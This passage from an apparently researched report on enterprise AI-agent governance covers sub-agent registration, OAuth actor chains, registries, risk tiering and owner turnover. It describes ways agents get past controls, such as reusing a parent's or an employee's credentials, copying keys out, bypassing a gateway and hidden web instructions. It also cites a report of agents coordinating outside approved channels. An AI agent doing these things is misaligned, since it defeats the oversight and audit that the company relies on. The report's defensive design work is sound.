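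Issuing a credential for every sub-agent takes time. If each one took two seconds, the larger company, which starts 12,000 sub-agents a day, would add a total of 6.7 hours of waiting a day. Few people would notice, because two seconds is less than 1% of a four-minute job. An outage would be worse. If the sub-agents' starts were spread evenly over eight office hours, losing the issuing service for one hour would block 1,500 of them. The company should decide beforehand which work must stop during an outage and which may continue without registration.

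AWS (2026) made its Agent Registry generally available on August 31. The registry can detect agents and MCP servers that run on AgentCore, the company's service for hosting agents, across all of a customer's accounts. This feature was still planned when the preview began in April, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS previews a cloud-agnostic registry for managing agentic fleets at scale* (2026). Once an administrator connects an account, new agents in it appear as draft records without any action by their builders. Other staff cannot find a draft in the registry's search until a reviewer approves it.

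Hiding an agent from search does not stop it from running. Caylent, a consultancy that helped AWS launch the registry, notes that registered agents keep running in their existing environments. AWS also describes getting credentials as a separate step that follows the customer's own procedure. A draft agent can therefore keep using any working keys it already has. To enforce registration, the customer has to link credentials to it, for example by issuing or cancelling an agent's credentials when the registry sends notice that the agent's record has changed status.

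A gateway can refuse a model or tool that is not on the approved list, as long as agents have no other route to it. The furniture maker could store its AI developer's key only on the gateway, give each agent a separate gateway key, and block direct connections to AI developers. An agent that requested an unlisted model would then get an error, and the gateway's log would record which agent had made the request. But if an engineer still had the developer's key in a settings file and could connect from home, an agent using that key could bypass the gateway.

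### Approving tools that agents write

A digital signature lets a harness check that a tool is the same file somebody approved. Software calculates a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents, and the approver signs it. Changing a single character changes the hash, so the harness can refuse the altered file. L3M uses hashes this way for certain build scripts. Only a person can approve one of these scripts, and any edit cancels the approval. The approval also covers the files the script includes and the other scripts it calls.

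If the invoice agent's part-number script needed such an approval, somebody would have to review it again whenever a supplier renumbered its parts. That is reasonable for a script several people rely on, but not for the throwaway scripts of an agent that writes 40 a day. A signature proves only who approved the file. The approver may have missed a fault, and the signature does not cover packages the script downloads when it runs.

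In L3M, agents must write most of their tools in a restricted form of Lean and declare what kinds of access each tool uses, such as reading files or fetching web pages. When the agent next starts, the harness checks the code and rejects it if it uses anything undeclared. An accepted tool receives only permissions the agent already has, and it cannot open a shell or call a model. The agent can therefore add these tools without anyone's approval. Eisenach and colleagues proved parts of this check, but they rely on argument and tests for the claim that it would contain a deliberately malicious tool.

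### Two agents in one token

When a sub-agent logs in to another system, its token can list the agents that came before it. The format comes from *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an extension of OAuth published by the IETF, which develops internet standards.

Suppose a clerk asks the invoice agent to check the 900-line invoice, and the agent starts a sub-agent called line-checker-0914. The sub-agent's token for the order database might contain this:

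```
{
  "iss": "https://login.furniture.example",
  "aud": "https://orders.furniture.example",
  "sub": "clerk@furniture.example",
  "scope": "orders.read",
  "exp": 1796635740,
  "act": {
    "sub": "line-checker-0914",
    "act": {
      "sub": "invoice-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The first two lines identify the login server that issued the token and the system that should accept it. The outer "sub" (subject) is the clerk the work is done for, "scope" limits the token to reading orders, and "exp" is the expiry time, 9:29 on December 7, 2026, in the format computers use. The outer "act" (actor) is the sub-agent now using the token, and the "act" inside it is the invoice agent, which had the task before. A third generation of agent would add another "act" to the nesting.

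To get this token, the sub-agent's software sends the login server the invoice agent's token, which already lists the clerk and the invoice agent, and a second token that identifies the sub-agent. The server can then check the inventory and refuse the request if the invoice agent has no entry. It can also check an optional field, "may_act", which lists who is allowed to act for the clerk.

Under the standard, earlier actors are informational only. When the order database decides whether to allow a request, it may consider the clerk, the scope and line-checker-0914, but it must ignore the invoice agent. Suppose the company wants to keep sub-agents of its web research agent out of the order database, because web pages can contain hidden instructions. The database cannot enforce that rule by reading the inner "act", so the login server has to apply it before issuing the token.

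The inner "act" also has no expiry time of its own. If staff disable the invoice agent at 9:20, its sub-agent's token may work for another nine minutes unless the database checks with the login server that the token is still valid. The standard's examples include tokens that last 60 seconds and others that last an hour. A company that wants to stop sub-agents quickly should choose lifetimes closer to 60 seconds.

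Three drafts from 2026 try to fill other gaps in the standard. McGuinness (2026) points out in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards don't represent delegated actors consistently across different kinds of token. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) propose rules for preserving and checking the chain of actors through successive exchanges, including options to show the receiving system the whole chain, part of it or only the current actor. *OAuth Actor Receipts* addresses the problem that, unless each earlier step has separately signed evidence, anyone reading the chain has to trust that the latest issuer copied it faithfully. All three drafts may still change.

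Trace identifiers are a simpler way to link a sub-agent to its parent. The harness gives the whole job one trace ID, and each step carries its own ID and the ID of the step that started it. If the gateway and the order database both log these IDs, staff can reconstruct the job across the two systems. But a trace ID doesn't grant permission, and it isn't proof by itself because software can leave it out or copy one from another job.

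### What exists and what is only proposed

*Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* describes a trial of six human resources agents on AWS. The software registered each agent as a draft, gave it five test questions, and recorded the scores. Four agents reached the published stage. The other two stayed at the approved stage because their model scored 0.22 for helpfulness in longer conversations, below the minimum of 0.70. One agent scored 0.80 for correctness in the first test, below the stated minimum of 0.90, but the results still marked it as passed. A registry can make a test score a condition of approval, but somebody has to check that the software enforces it.

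The researchers tested the rule for overdue reviews by changing dates in the records, and only simulated an agent losing its published status. They designed all six agents in advance, so they did not test what happens when one agent starts another.

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a legal registration system for agents. Each sub-agent would have a "child entry" under its parent's entry from its first action. A plug-in attached to the parent would check every action in advance and block requests from any sub-agent without such an entry. Outside organisations that had joined the system, such as banks, would also refuse these requests. The company would decide beforehand how many sub-agents an agent may create, how many generations of sub-agents are allowed, and which models and computers they may run on.

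Under the proposal, a parent also could not approve its own sub-agent's request for human permission. If the sub-agents sent a person more requests than the agreed rate, the system would reduce their permissions or suspend the creation of new sub-agents. A simulation comparing this system with current controls is under way but has no published results. The paper calls its claim that the system prevents unauthorised sub-agents a design claim, and it leaves the detailed rules for limiting delegated permissions to later work.

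*When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) proposes a registry that would record a sub-agent's permissions when it starts and prevent a parent from granting permissions it lacks. Columbus reports a different approach, demonstrated by CrowdStrike, whose software detected an engineer's Claude agent and registered it with an identity service, with no person involved. This is fast, but it makes existence the condition for registration, rather than the other way round, so the agent gets an identity before anyone has decided whether it should exist.

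| Source | Status | What happens to a new agent or sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenach and colleagues | Built; individual checks proved | L3M records it and refuses permissions wider than its parent's |
| AWS | On sale | The registry lists agents it detects on AgentCore as drafts, but does not stop them |
| *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* | Trial with six agents | Not tested for sub-agents |
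| CrowdStrike, reported by Columbus | Demonstrated | The software registers a detected agent automatically |
| *Law at the Speed of AI* | Proposed; simulation under way | The parent's plug-in would refuse a sub-agent without a child entry |
| Cai and colleagues | Proposed | A registry would record its permissions and check them against its parent's |
| Prasad and colleagues | Draft standard | Its tokens would carry a chain that other systems could check |

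L3M comes closest to enforcing registration at creation, but only for agents that run inside it. None of this work measures how many unregistered agents a real company would still have after adopting it.

### Where enforcement fails

A sub-agent running inside its parent's process doesn't need its own credential. *Law at the Speed of AI* acknowledges that a sub-agent started outside the supported software would get no delegated credential, and expects other systems to refuse it. But if the sub-agent uses the credential of its parent, the invoice agent, the order database receives a valid request and has no basis for rejecting it. The parent's permissions still limit the damage the sub-agent can do. Only the harness can tell the sub-agent's requests from its parent's, so a company that rents a coding agent depends on what the vendor's harness records or lets the company control.

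A separate program can also use its parent's token, since most tokens work for whoever holds them. A login server can tie a token to a secret that a program must prove it has, but two programs running under the same account on one computer may both be able to read that secret. Eisenach and colleagues concede that L3M has a related weakness, because an agent that can read a key can copy it into a file it is allowed to send out. L3M's protection also ends if somebody gives an agent an unrestricted shell.

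An agent that uses a person's credentials can evade the rule more completely. Columbus quotes George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, as saying of agents, "They're using the user's identity." If a buyer at the furniture maker lets an agent use her open browser session, she is already logged in to the mail service, which does not check whether the agent has an entry. Token exchange can cause the same problem. Software that sends the login server only the buyer's token, and nothing identifying the agent, can receive a token that makes it look like the buyer. The company can set its login server to reject such requests. It can also require a tap on a physical security key before anyone changes a supplier's bank details, though an agent in her browser could still read her mail.

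Some work needs no permission from a shared system, such as using a script and an open-weight model to process invoices that an engineer has already saved on a laptop. *Law at the Speed of AI* accepts that registration cannot prevent people from running open-weight models on hardware outside the system. Registration can only reduce what those agents obtain from organisations that check for it.

Companies that use several registries also have to keep them consistent. *What Is AWS Agent Registry?* (Winks, 2026), an article for a company that sells data catalogues, notes that approval in AWS's registry doesn't carry over to Microsoft's unless somebody connects them. If a company retired 300 agents a year, each with a record in three registries, and staff updated each record correctly 98% of the time, all three records would be right for 94% of the agents (0.98³). About 18 agents a year would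 still be approved in at least one registry. The company should choose one inventory whose status decides access, and have the other registries copy it.

The company also cannot rely on agents' own reports as the only record of what they have started, because the evaluation organisation METR reported in August 2026 that agents had coordinated outside approved channels.

### Owners who leave and agents that retire

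Registration at creation records who was responsible on the first day. If a company has 300 agents with one owner each, and 15% of its staff leave every year, about 45 agents a year will lose their owner. If each agent has two owners who leave independently at that rate, only about seven agents will lose both in the same year.

Whether an agent stops when an employee leaves depends on whose authority it uses. An agent that gets its tokens by acting for a clerk should stop when the company closes the clerk's account, because the login server will issue no more tokens. An agent with its own account will keep running. The invoice agent has its own account, so it could keep drafting payments for months after the head of accounts payable had left.

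The Canadian government's rule to pause, reassign or deactivate such an agent needs a deadline and somebody to enforce it. The furniture maker could connect its staff records to the inventory, so that an owner's departure alerts the finance director and starts a 14-day deadline. During that time the agent could match invoices but not draft payments. If nobody accepted ownership, the directory would disable the agent's account. The new owner should review the agent's purpose and permissions before accepting, since changing the name in the owner field doesn't mean anyone has looked at them.

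*Law at the Speed of AI* would go further and allow no entry with unclear ownership. An agent cut off from its owner would lose its authority when its credential expired or when it had gone too long without contacting the system that controls it. An abandoned agent would therefore stop even if everybody had forgotten it. But a useful agent would also stop if its owner missed a renewal notice, so the company needs to send the notice to more than one person.

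A reviewer can retire an agent's record in AWS's registry at any stage by marking it as deprecated, but somebody still has to cancel the agent's credentials and shut down its program. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* proposes a grace period, 30 days in its example, so that other agents can switch to a replacement before the old one shuts down.

L3M retires an agent's sub-agents along with it, starting with the most recent generation, so that none are orphaned. It deletes their permissions, so nothing can run under those identities again, but keeps their logs. A company that copied this approach would first have to check what else depends on the sub-agents. If the invoice agent had created a scheduled job that the warehouse now relies on, retiring the agent and everything it created would stop that job. Somebody should give the job a new owner and its own credential first. Staff also need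 to cancel any keys that outside companies issued separately, because closing the parent's account does not cancel them.

### List first or limit first?

Security specialists disagree about whether a company should begin by listing its agents or by limiting what they can do. Andrew Obadiaru, security chief at the testing firm Cobalt and a former auditor, told Columbus that the first step is "to know what you have". He would identify the agents, work out what each can access, and only then buy tools to control them. CJ Moses, Amazon's security chief, puts more weight on limits, though he did not argue against keeping a list. He said that an agent's scope "should never be more than the individual that is operating it", and that the infrastructure, not the agent's own reasoning, should enforce this.

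The best argument for limits is that they also apply to agents nobody has found. If the order database refuses every request to delete records, it doesn't matter whether the request came from an approved agent, a sub-agent that exists for two minutes or a script on an engineer's laptop. An inventory entry alone doesn't block any of these requests. Limits also hold when an attacker takes over an approved agent, which is the case L3M is designed for. L3M assumes that hidden instructions will sometimes succeed, and considers what the agent could then do.

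Limits can still allow too much. The head of accounts payable can release payments, so an agent restricted to her permissions could release them too, although the company never meant it to. An agent can also send thousands of emails in the time she takes to write one. To set a tighter limit, staff need to know what the agent is for, which an inventory entry records. Without an inventory, staff who tighten a permission find out which agents needed it only when something stops working.

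Limits on each agent also miss risks that come from combinations of agents, such as the three agents that could together pay a supplier that doesn't exist while each stayed within its own permissions. When a tool turns out to be faulty, limits reduce the damage but don't show which agents used it.

The disagreement matters less where systems refuse access by default. If every permission has to come from one service, that service creates a record whenever it sets a limit, and the company gets its list as a by-product. In L3M, for example, the ledger that records agents also holds the permissions that the system checks. Most companies, however, start from broad access that staff granted over many years, and few have restricted agents much. Columbus cites a July 2026 survey of 116 enterprises in which only 18% isolated their highest-risk agents.

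Such a company can set its first limits before it has a complete list of agents, as long as it knows which systems can do serious harm. The list of those systems is much shorter and changes slowly. The furniture maker may have only two systems that can release payments. It could require a registered identity and a clerk's approval on both within weeks, while the search for agents continues. The refusal log would then show every agent that was denied access, and the agent's owner would have a good reason to register it.

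## Which agents need a full record and review?

A company that has found thousands of agents cannot examine each one closely. Tiering means sorting agents by the harm they could do. Agents in the top tier get a full inventory entry and a careful review by people who did not build them, while agents in the bottom tier get a short record and automatic checks. This saves a lot of work, but only if the company puts each agent in the right tier at the start and moves it when the harm it could do changes.

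### How the OCC suggests rating an agent

The OCC's November 2026 framework, which guides examiners and does not bind banks, includes an example of a tiering method. The OCC says a bank may base a rating on the potential consequences of failure or misuse, the transfer of agency (how much of a decision or action the bank has handed over to software), and the degree of human oversight. The OCC prefers these criteria to technical sophistication.

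Morrison Foerster's summary lists nine factors that a bank could consider. The furniture maker could apply them to its invoice agent like this.

| Factor | The invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Consequence of its decisions | A wrong match could lead to a wrong payment |
| Reversibility | A clerk can delete a draft, but a payment already sent is hard to recover |
| Customer and financial impact | Affects suppliers and the company's cash, but not customers directly |
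| Autonomy | Writes to suppliers without asking; cannot release payments |
| Data sensitivity | Reads supplier bank details and prices |
| Explainability | Staff can check each match against the order |
| Provenance | The finance systems team built it on a rented model |
| Scope of permissions | Reads orders, sends mail, creates payment drafts |
| Interdependencies | Other agents add suppliers and release small payments |

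The OCC says higher consequences may justify tighter limits on autonomy, more direct human oversight, more independent validation and better preparation for failures. Human oversight therefore both affects an agent's rating and depends on it, so a company's reasoning could become circular. It might put the invoice agent in a low tier because a clerk checks every payment, then stop the checks because the agent is in a low tier. The company can avoid this by rating each agent as if nobody were checking its work, and recording the checks separately.

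State examiners may soon apply risk tiers to AI at many more banks. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September 2026 their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

### Ranking by materiality

SR 26-2, the American guidance on conventional bank models, ranks models by materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the bank's decisions depend on the model's output, and a bank can measure it by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is what the model is for, which a bank has to judge. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies generally consider a model riskier if it helps a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks.

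The agencies treat a model's inherent risk separately. It depends on factors such as the model's complexity, assumptions and data quality. A simple formula that prices $2 billion of mortgages could therefore deserve more attention than a complex model that forecasts how much paper the branches will use. For immaterial models, risk management may consist of identifying them, monitoring their performance and watching for conditions that could make them material, so even these models need some record.

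SR 26-2 doesn't cover agents, but materiality is relevant to them too. Newsroom America reports that OCC examiners are to tailor their work to the materiality of each AI use. An agent's exposure needs a different measure from a credit model's, because an agent can act on its conclusions instead of only producing a number. If the invoice agent normally drafts $50,000 of payments a day but has no upper limit, a fault could cause it to draft payments for far more. The company should therefore base the agent's exposure on what its permissions allow rather than on its usual workload.

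### The US government's single category

Federal agencies use a simpler scheme for their own AI. It has a single "high-impact AI" category for uses that need extra scrutiny because they could affect the public's rights or safety, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). The legal news site National Law Review explains that a use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with certain effects, including legal, material or binding ones. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees the scheme, requires agencies to apply minimum risk management practices to every high-impact use.

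OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) allows agencies to certify common commercial AI in bulk, because OMB considers it impracticable to report every use individually. Agencies must still report each high-impact use separately.

The yes-or-no test is quicker to apply than nine factors, but it was designed for AI that informs decisions about people. An agent that could delete an agency's own files makes no such decision, so it might fall outside the category. The same agent would rate highly under the OCC's factors because the deletion would be hard to reverse.

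The General Services Administration, which handles property and purchasing for the federal government, sorts its AI partly by technical complexity, the criterion the OCC plays down. Its three tiers are also based on integration and mission impact, according to *Strategies for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Whitman, 2025), and the lowest tier is for chatbots that staff use. These tiers make sense as a plan for adopting AI, but they would be a poor guide to which agents to review, because a short script would rank low on complexity even if it had authority to cancel contracts.

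The federal figures give a rough idea of how many uses a consequence test selects. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a republished copy of the data, counts 445 as high-impact, or about 12%. The high-impact share of all federal AI is probably lower, since the individual listings leave out many ordinary commercial uses.

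### Reviewing 18,000 agents

CrowdStrike's software found 18,000 agents at one company. If a full review takes 40 hours, reviewing them all would take 720,000 hours, or a year's work for 400 people at 1,800 hours each, so tiering is necessary. With three tiers, the company could divide the work like this.

| Tier | Agents that belong in it | Number | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
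| High | Could do serious harm before anyone could stop or reverse it | 180 (1%) | 40 | 7,200 |
| Middle | Can change records or contact outsiders, but staff can usually catch mistakes | 1,620 (9%) | 4 | 6,480 |
| Low | Read harmless data or write drafts for a person | 16,200 (90%) | Automatic checks only | 0 |
| All | | 18,000 | | 13,680 |

The total is 7.6 person-years, about 2% of the original figure. The automatic checks could confirm that each low-tier agent still has an owner, uses an approved model and has only the permissions in its record.

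The actual workload would be somewhat higher. Sorting the agents into tiers, at five minutes each, adds 1,500 hours. If the automatic checks flag 2% of low-tier agents each month, and each alert takes 15 minutes, that adds 972 hours a year and brings the total to about nine person-years. The total depends heavily on the size of the top tier. If 12% of the agents needed a full review, as in the federal inventory, those reviews alone would take 48 person-years.

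The drawback of this saving is that mistakes in the lowest tier go unexamined. The tier is so large that even a small error rate produces many mistakes. If 1% of its 16,200 agents belong in the top tier, 162 high-consequence agents would get no review and only 180 would, so the company would miss nearly half of them. To miss no more than 5%, it could misplace only nine, or one in every 1,800 low-tier agents.

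Better sorting may therefore be more useful than deeper reviews. A second person could check each low-tier rating for 15 minutes, which would take 4,050 hours in total. If that person caught half of the mistakes, they would find 81 high-consequence agents. The company could recover 3,600 of those hours by cutting each full review from 40 hours to 20. This would be a bad trade only if reviewers usually find something serious in the second 20 hours.

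Checking a random sample takes less time, but it mainly helps estimate how many agents are misplaced. Four-hour reviews of 300 low-tier agents would take 1,200 hours and find about three of the 162 misplaced agents. Based on three mistakes in the sample, the whole tier could contain anywhere from about 30 to 470. Even if the sample had no mistakes, the tier could still contain about 160. The company would find more misplaced agents by concentrating on low-tier agents with unusual permissions, but it would still need a smaller random sample to catch kinds of mistake it had not expected.

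### When an agent outgrows its tier

An agent's rating can become wrong as soon as its permissions change. The invoice agent belongs in the middle tier while a clerk releases its payments. If, during a busy week, an engineer lets the agent release them itself, it immediately belongs in the top tier.

Annual reviews are too slow to catch such changes. If 0.1% of the 16,200 low-tier agents, or about 16, gained a dangerous permission each month, each would wait six months on average for a new rating, and about 97 would be in the wrong tier at any time. If the company rated them again within a day, usually no more than one would be in the wrong tier.

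According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework suggests reassessing a use when it changes materially. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) similarly recommends that developers of advanced AI models repeat the classification from before training until after release. For agents, the service that grants permissions can trigger the new rating. It should withhold the new permission until somebody has finished the rating, so that the agent can't use it first.

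Software should compare each change with a short list of dangerous powers and send only the matches to a reviewer, because people can't review every change. If each of the 18,000 agents changed once a month and each new rating took five minutes, the ratings would take 18,000 hours a year, more than all the reviews in the three-tier plan.

A new version of a tool should also trigger a check, even if the agent's permissions haven't changed. For example, an update to an MCP server might add a delete function to a tool the agent already uses.

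Human oversight can weaken as an agent's workload grows, even if the software doesn't change. The OCC's framework distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves an action before it happens, from a human on the loop, who monitors the agent and can intervene. A clerk who approves 40 payment drafts a day can spend six minutes on each and finish in four hours. If the agent starts producing 400 drafts a day, the clerk has 72 seconds for each, even working a full eight hours. The inventory would still record a human in the loop, although the clerk could no longer check much. The framework lists operating volume as one reason to adjust human involvement, and a sharp rise in volume should also prompt a new rating.

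### What tier does a sub-agent get?

A simple rule is to give each sub-agent the highest tier in its chain, whether that tier comes from its own access or from an agent above it. Suppose the invoice agent is in the top tier because it can release payments. Its sub-agent only reads invoice lines, but if the sub-agent wrongly reports no discrepancies, the invoice agent may pay the bill. The rule also stops an owner from avoiding review by moving risky work to a sub-agent in a lower tier.

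Inheriting the parent's tier adds little work for short-lived sub-agents, because they share their parent's entry and review. It adds much more for saved sub-agents, which have their own entries. If each of the 180 top-tier agents had three saved sub-agents, the company would have 540 more agents to review, which would take 21,600 hours. The company could allow a lower tier for a sub-agent that has its own restricted credential, provided that a person or a separate program checks its output before the parent acts on it.

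Risk can also pass upwards. A low-tier agent that can give work to a payment agent can cause payments, so its rating should reflect what it can get other agents to do. But if ratings spread in both directions without limit, one payment agent would put every agent connected to it in the top tier. The company has to decide where the spread stops, for example at a clerk who approves each request. It also needs reliable lineage records, because nobody can work out which tier a saved script inherits without knowing where the script came from.

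### Low-tier agents that are dangerous together

Rating agents one at a time misses risky combinations, such as the three agents that could together pay a supplier that does not exist. Nobody could check every combination, since 16,200 agents form about 131 million pairs. The company can assign a tier to the whole process of paying suppliers and give every agent that takes part the same tier. This works if the inventory records each agent's use case, but it misses combinations that cross departments. Staff can find some of these by listing the databases that agents from several departments can change.

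Singapore's framework for agents lists cascading failures as a risk, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore introduces new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework's risk factors include an agent's links to external systems and data, which the agent's owner may know little about.

Many agents that each pose little risk can also depend on the same faulty tool. If 9,000 low-tier agents use one currency converter, and an error in it costs the company $20 a day per agent, the company loses $180,000 a day. No owner would have had a reason to put an agent in a higher tier over a possible loss of $20 a day. The company therefore needs to rate tools and AI models too, according to everything that depends on them.

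Investors and regulators made a similar mistake in the early 2000s. They treated all debt with the top AAA rating as low risk, whether it was company bonds or repackaged mortgage debt (Systemic Risk Centre, 2025). Much of the mortgage debt depended on house prices, so when they fell, many of these supposedly safe investments lost value together.

### Owners who prefer a low rating

An owner who gives an agent a high rating has to wait for a 40-hour review, while one who gives it a low rating can start using it the same day. Even honest owners may convince themselves that a low rating is right. SR 26-2 mentions this kind of conflict of interest between model developers and validators.

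In the federal inventory, AI Analytics counts 110 systems that agencies decided were not high-impact, even though they fell into categories presumed to be. That is about one for every four systems rated high-impact. Many of these decisions may be right, since a broad presumption will cover some harmless systems. The inventory labels the 110 systems separately, so an auditor could find them and check whether any were rated for convenience.

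A company could copy this by having software propose a tier based on the agent's permissions. An owner could lower the tier only with a written reason and the agreement of someone outside the owner's department. The agent's entry would keep both the proposed tier and the lowered one.

The company can also make a low rating less attractive by barring agents below the top tier from actions such as releasing payments, deleting records or granting permissions. An owner whose agent needs to do one of these things then has a reason to ask for the review. IMDA likewise suggests limiting agents' access to tools and outside systems at the planning stage.

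Barring powers also reduces the damage from wrong ratings. If 120 of the 162 misplaced agents were dangerous only because they held a barred power, the company would still have to deal with the other 42. One of those might answer customers' questions about assembling bunk beds. It can only send messages, but a wrong answer could injure a child. The bar also fails when an agent uses an employee's login.

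### Agents that have no tier

A company can only assign tiers to agents it has found. If the company's searches missed another 2,000 agents and 1% of them are high-consequence, 20 more agents need a full review. The share could be much higher, because nobody approved these agents or limited what they could do. At 10%, 200 more agents would need a full review, which is more than the company has reviewed. The company could still truthfully report that it had reviewed every agent in its top tier, because the missed agents have no tier.

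Agents that a search has just found need a temporary status until somebody rates them. The company could let them keep running but deny them the barred powers, which would stop some useful work until the agents' owners came forward. Treating them all as top-tier instead would require 708,000 hours of review for 17,700 newly found agents.

Another approach is to rank systems and data by sensitivity before looking for agents. A large company might have 400 systems, and assessing each for four hours would take 1,600 hours, less than one person-year. The company could then put its strictest access rules on the 20 most sensitive systems, which would also limit undiscovered agents. Staff could check those systems' access logs to see which accounts use them, and look first for the agents behind those accounts.

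This avoids only part of the problem. The list of systems is also an inventory and can have gaps, as JPL's register of applications did. Data can also be copied elsewhere, for example when an engineer exports the supplier database to a spreadsheet that nobody has ranked. Agents that use employees' logins are still hard to spot.

Ordinary data can also become sensitive when combined. The furniture maker might give a low rank to its delivery addresses and to customers' messages about when they will be away, but an agent that reads both could list empty houses. The agent that gives advice about bunk beds may need no sensitive data, so the company would have to find the agent itself to discover the risk.
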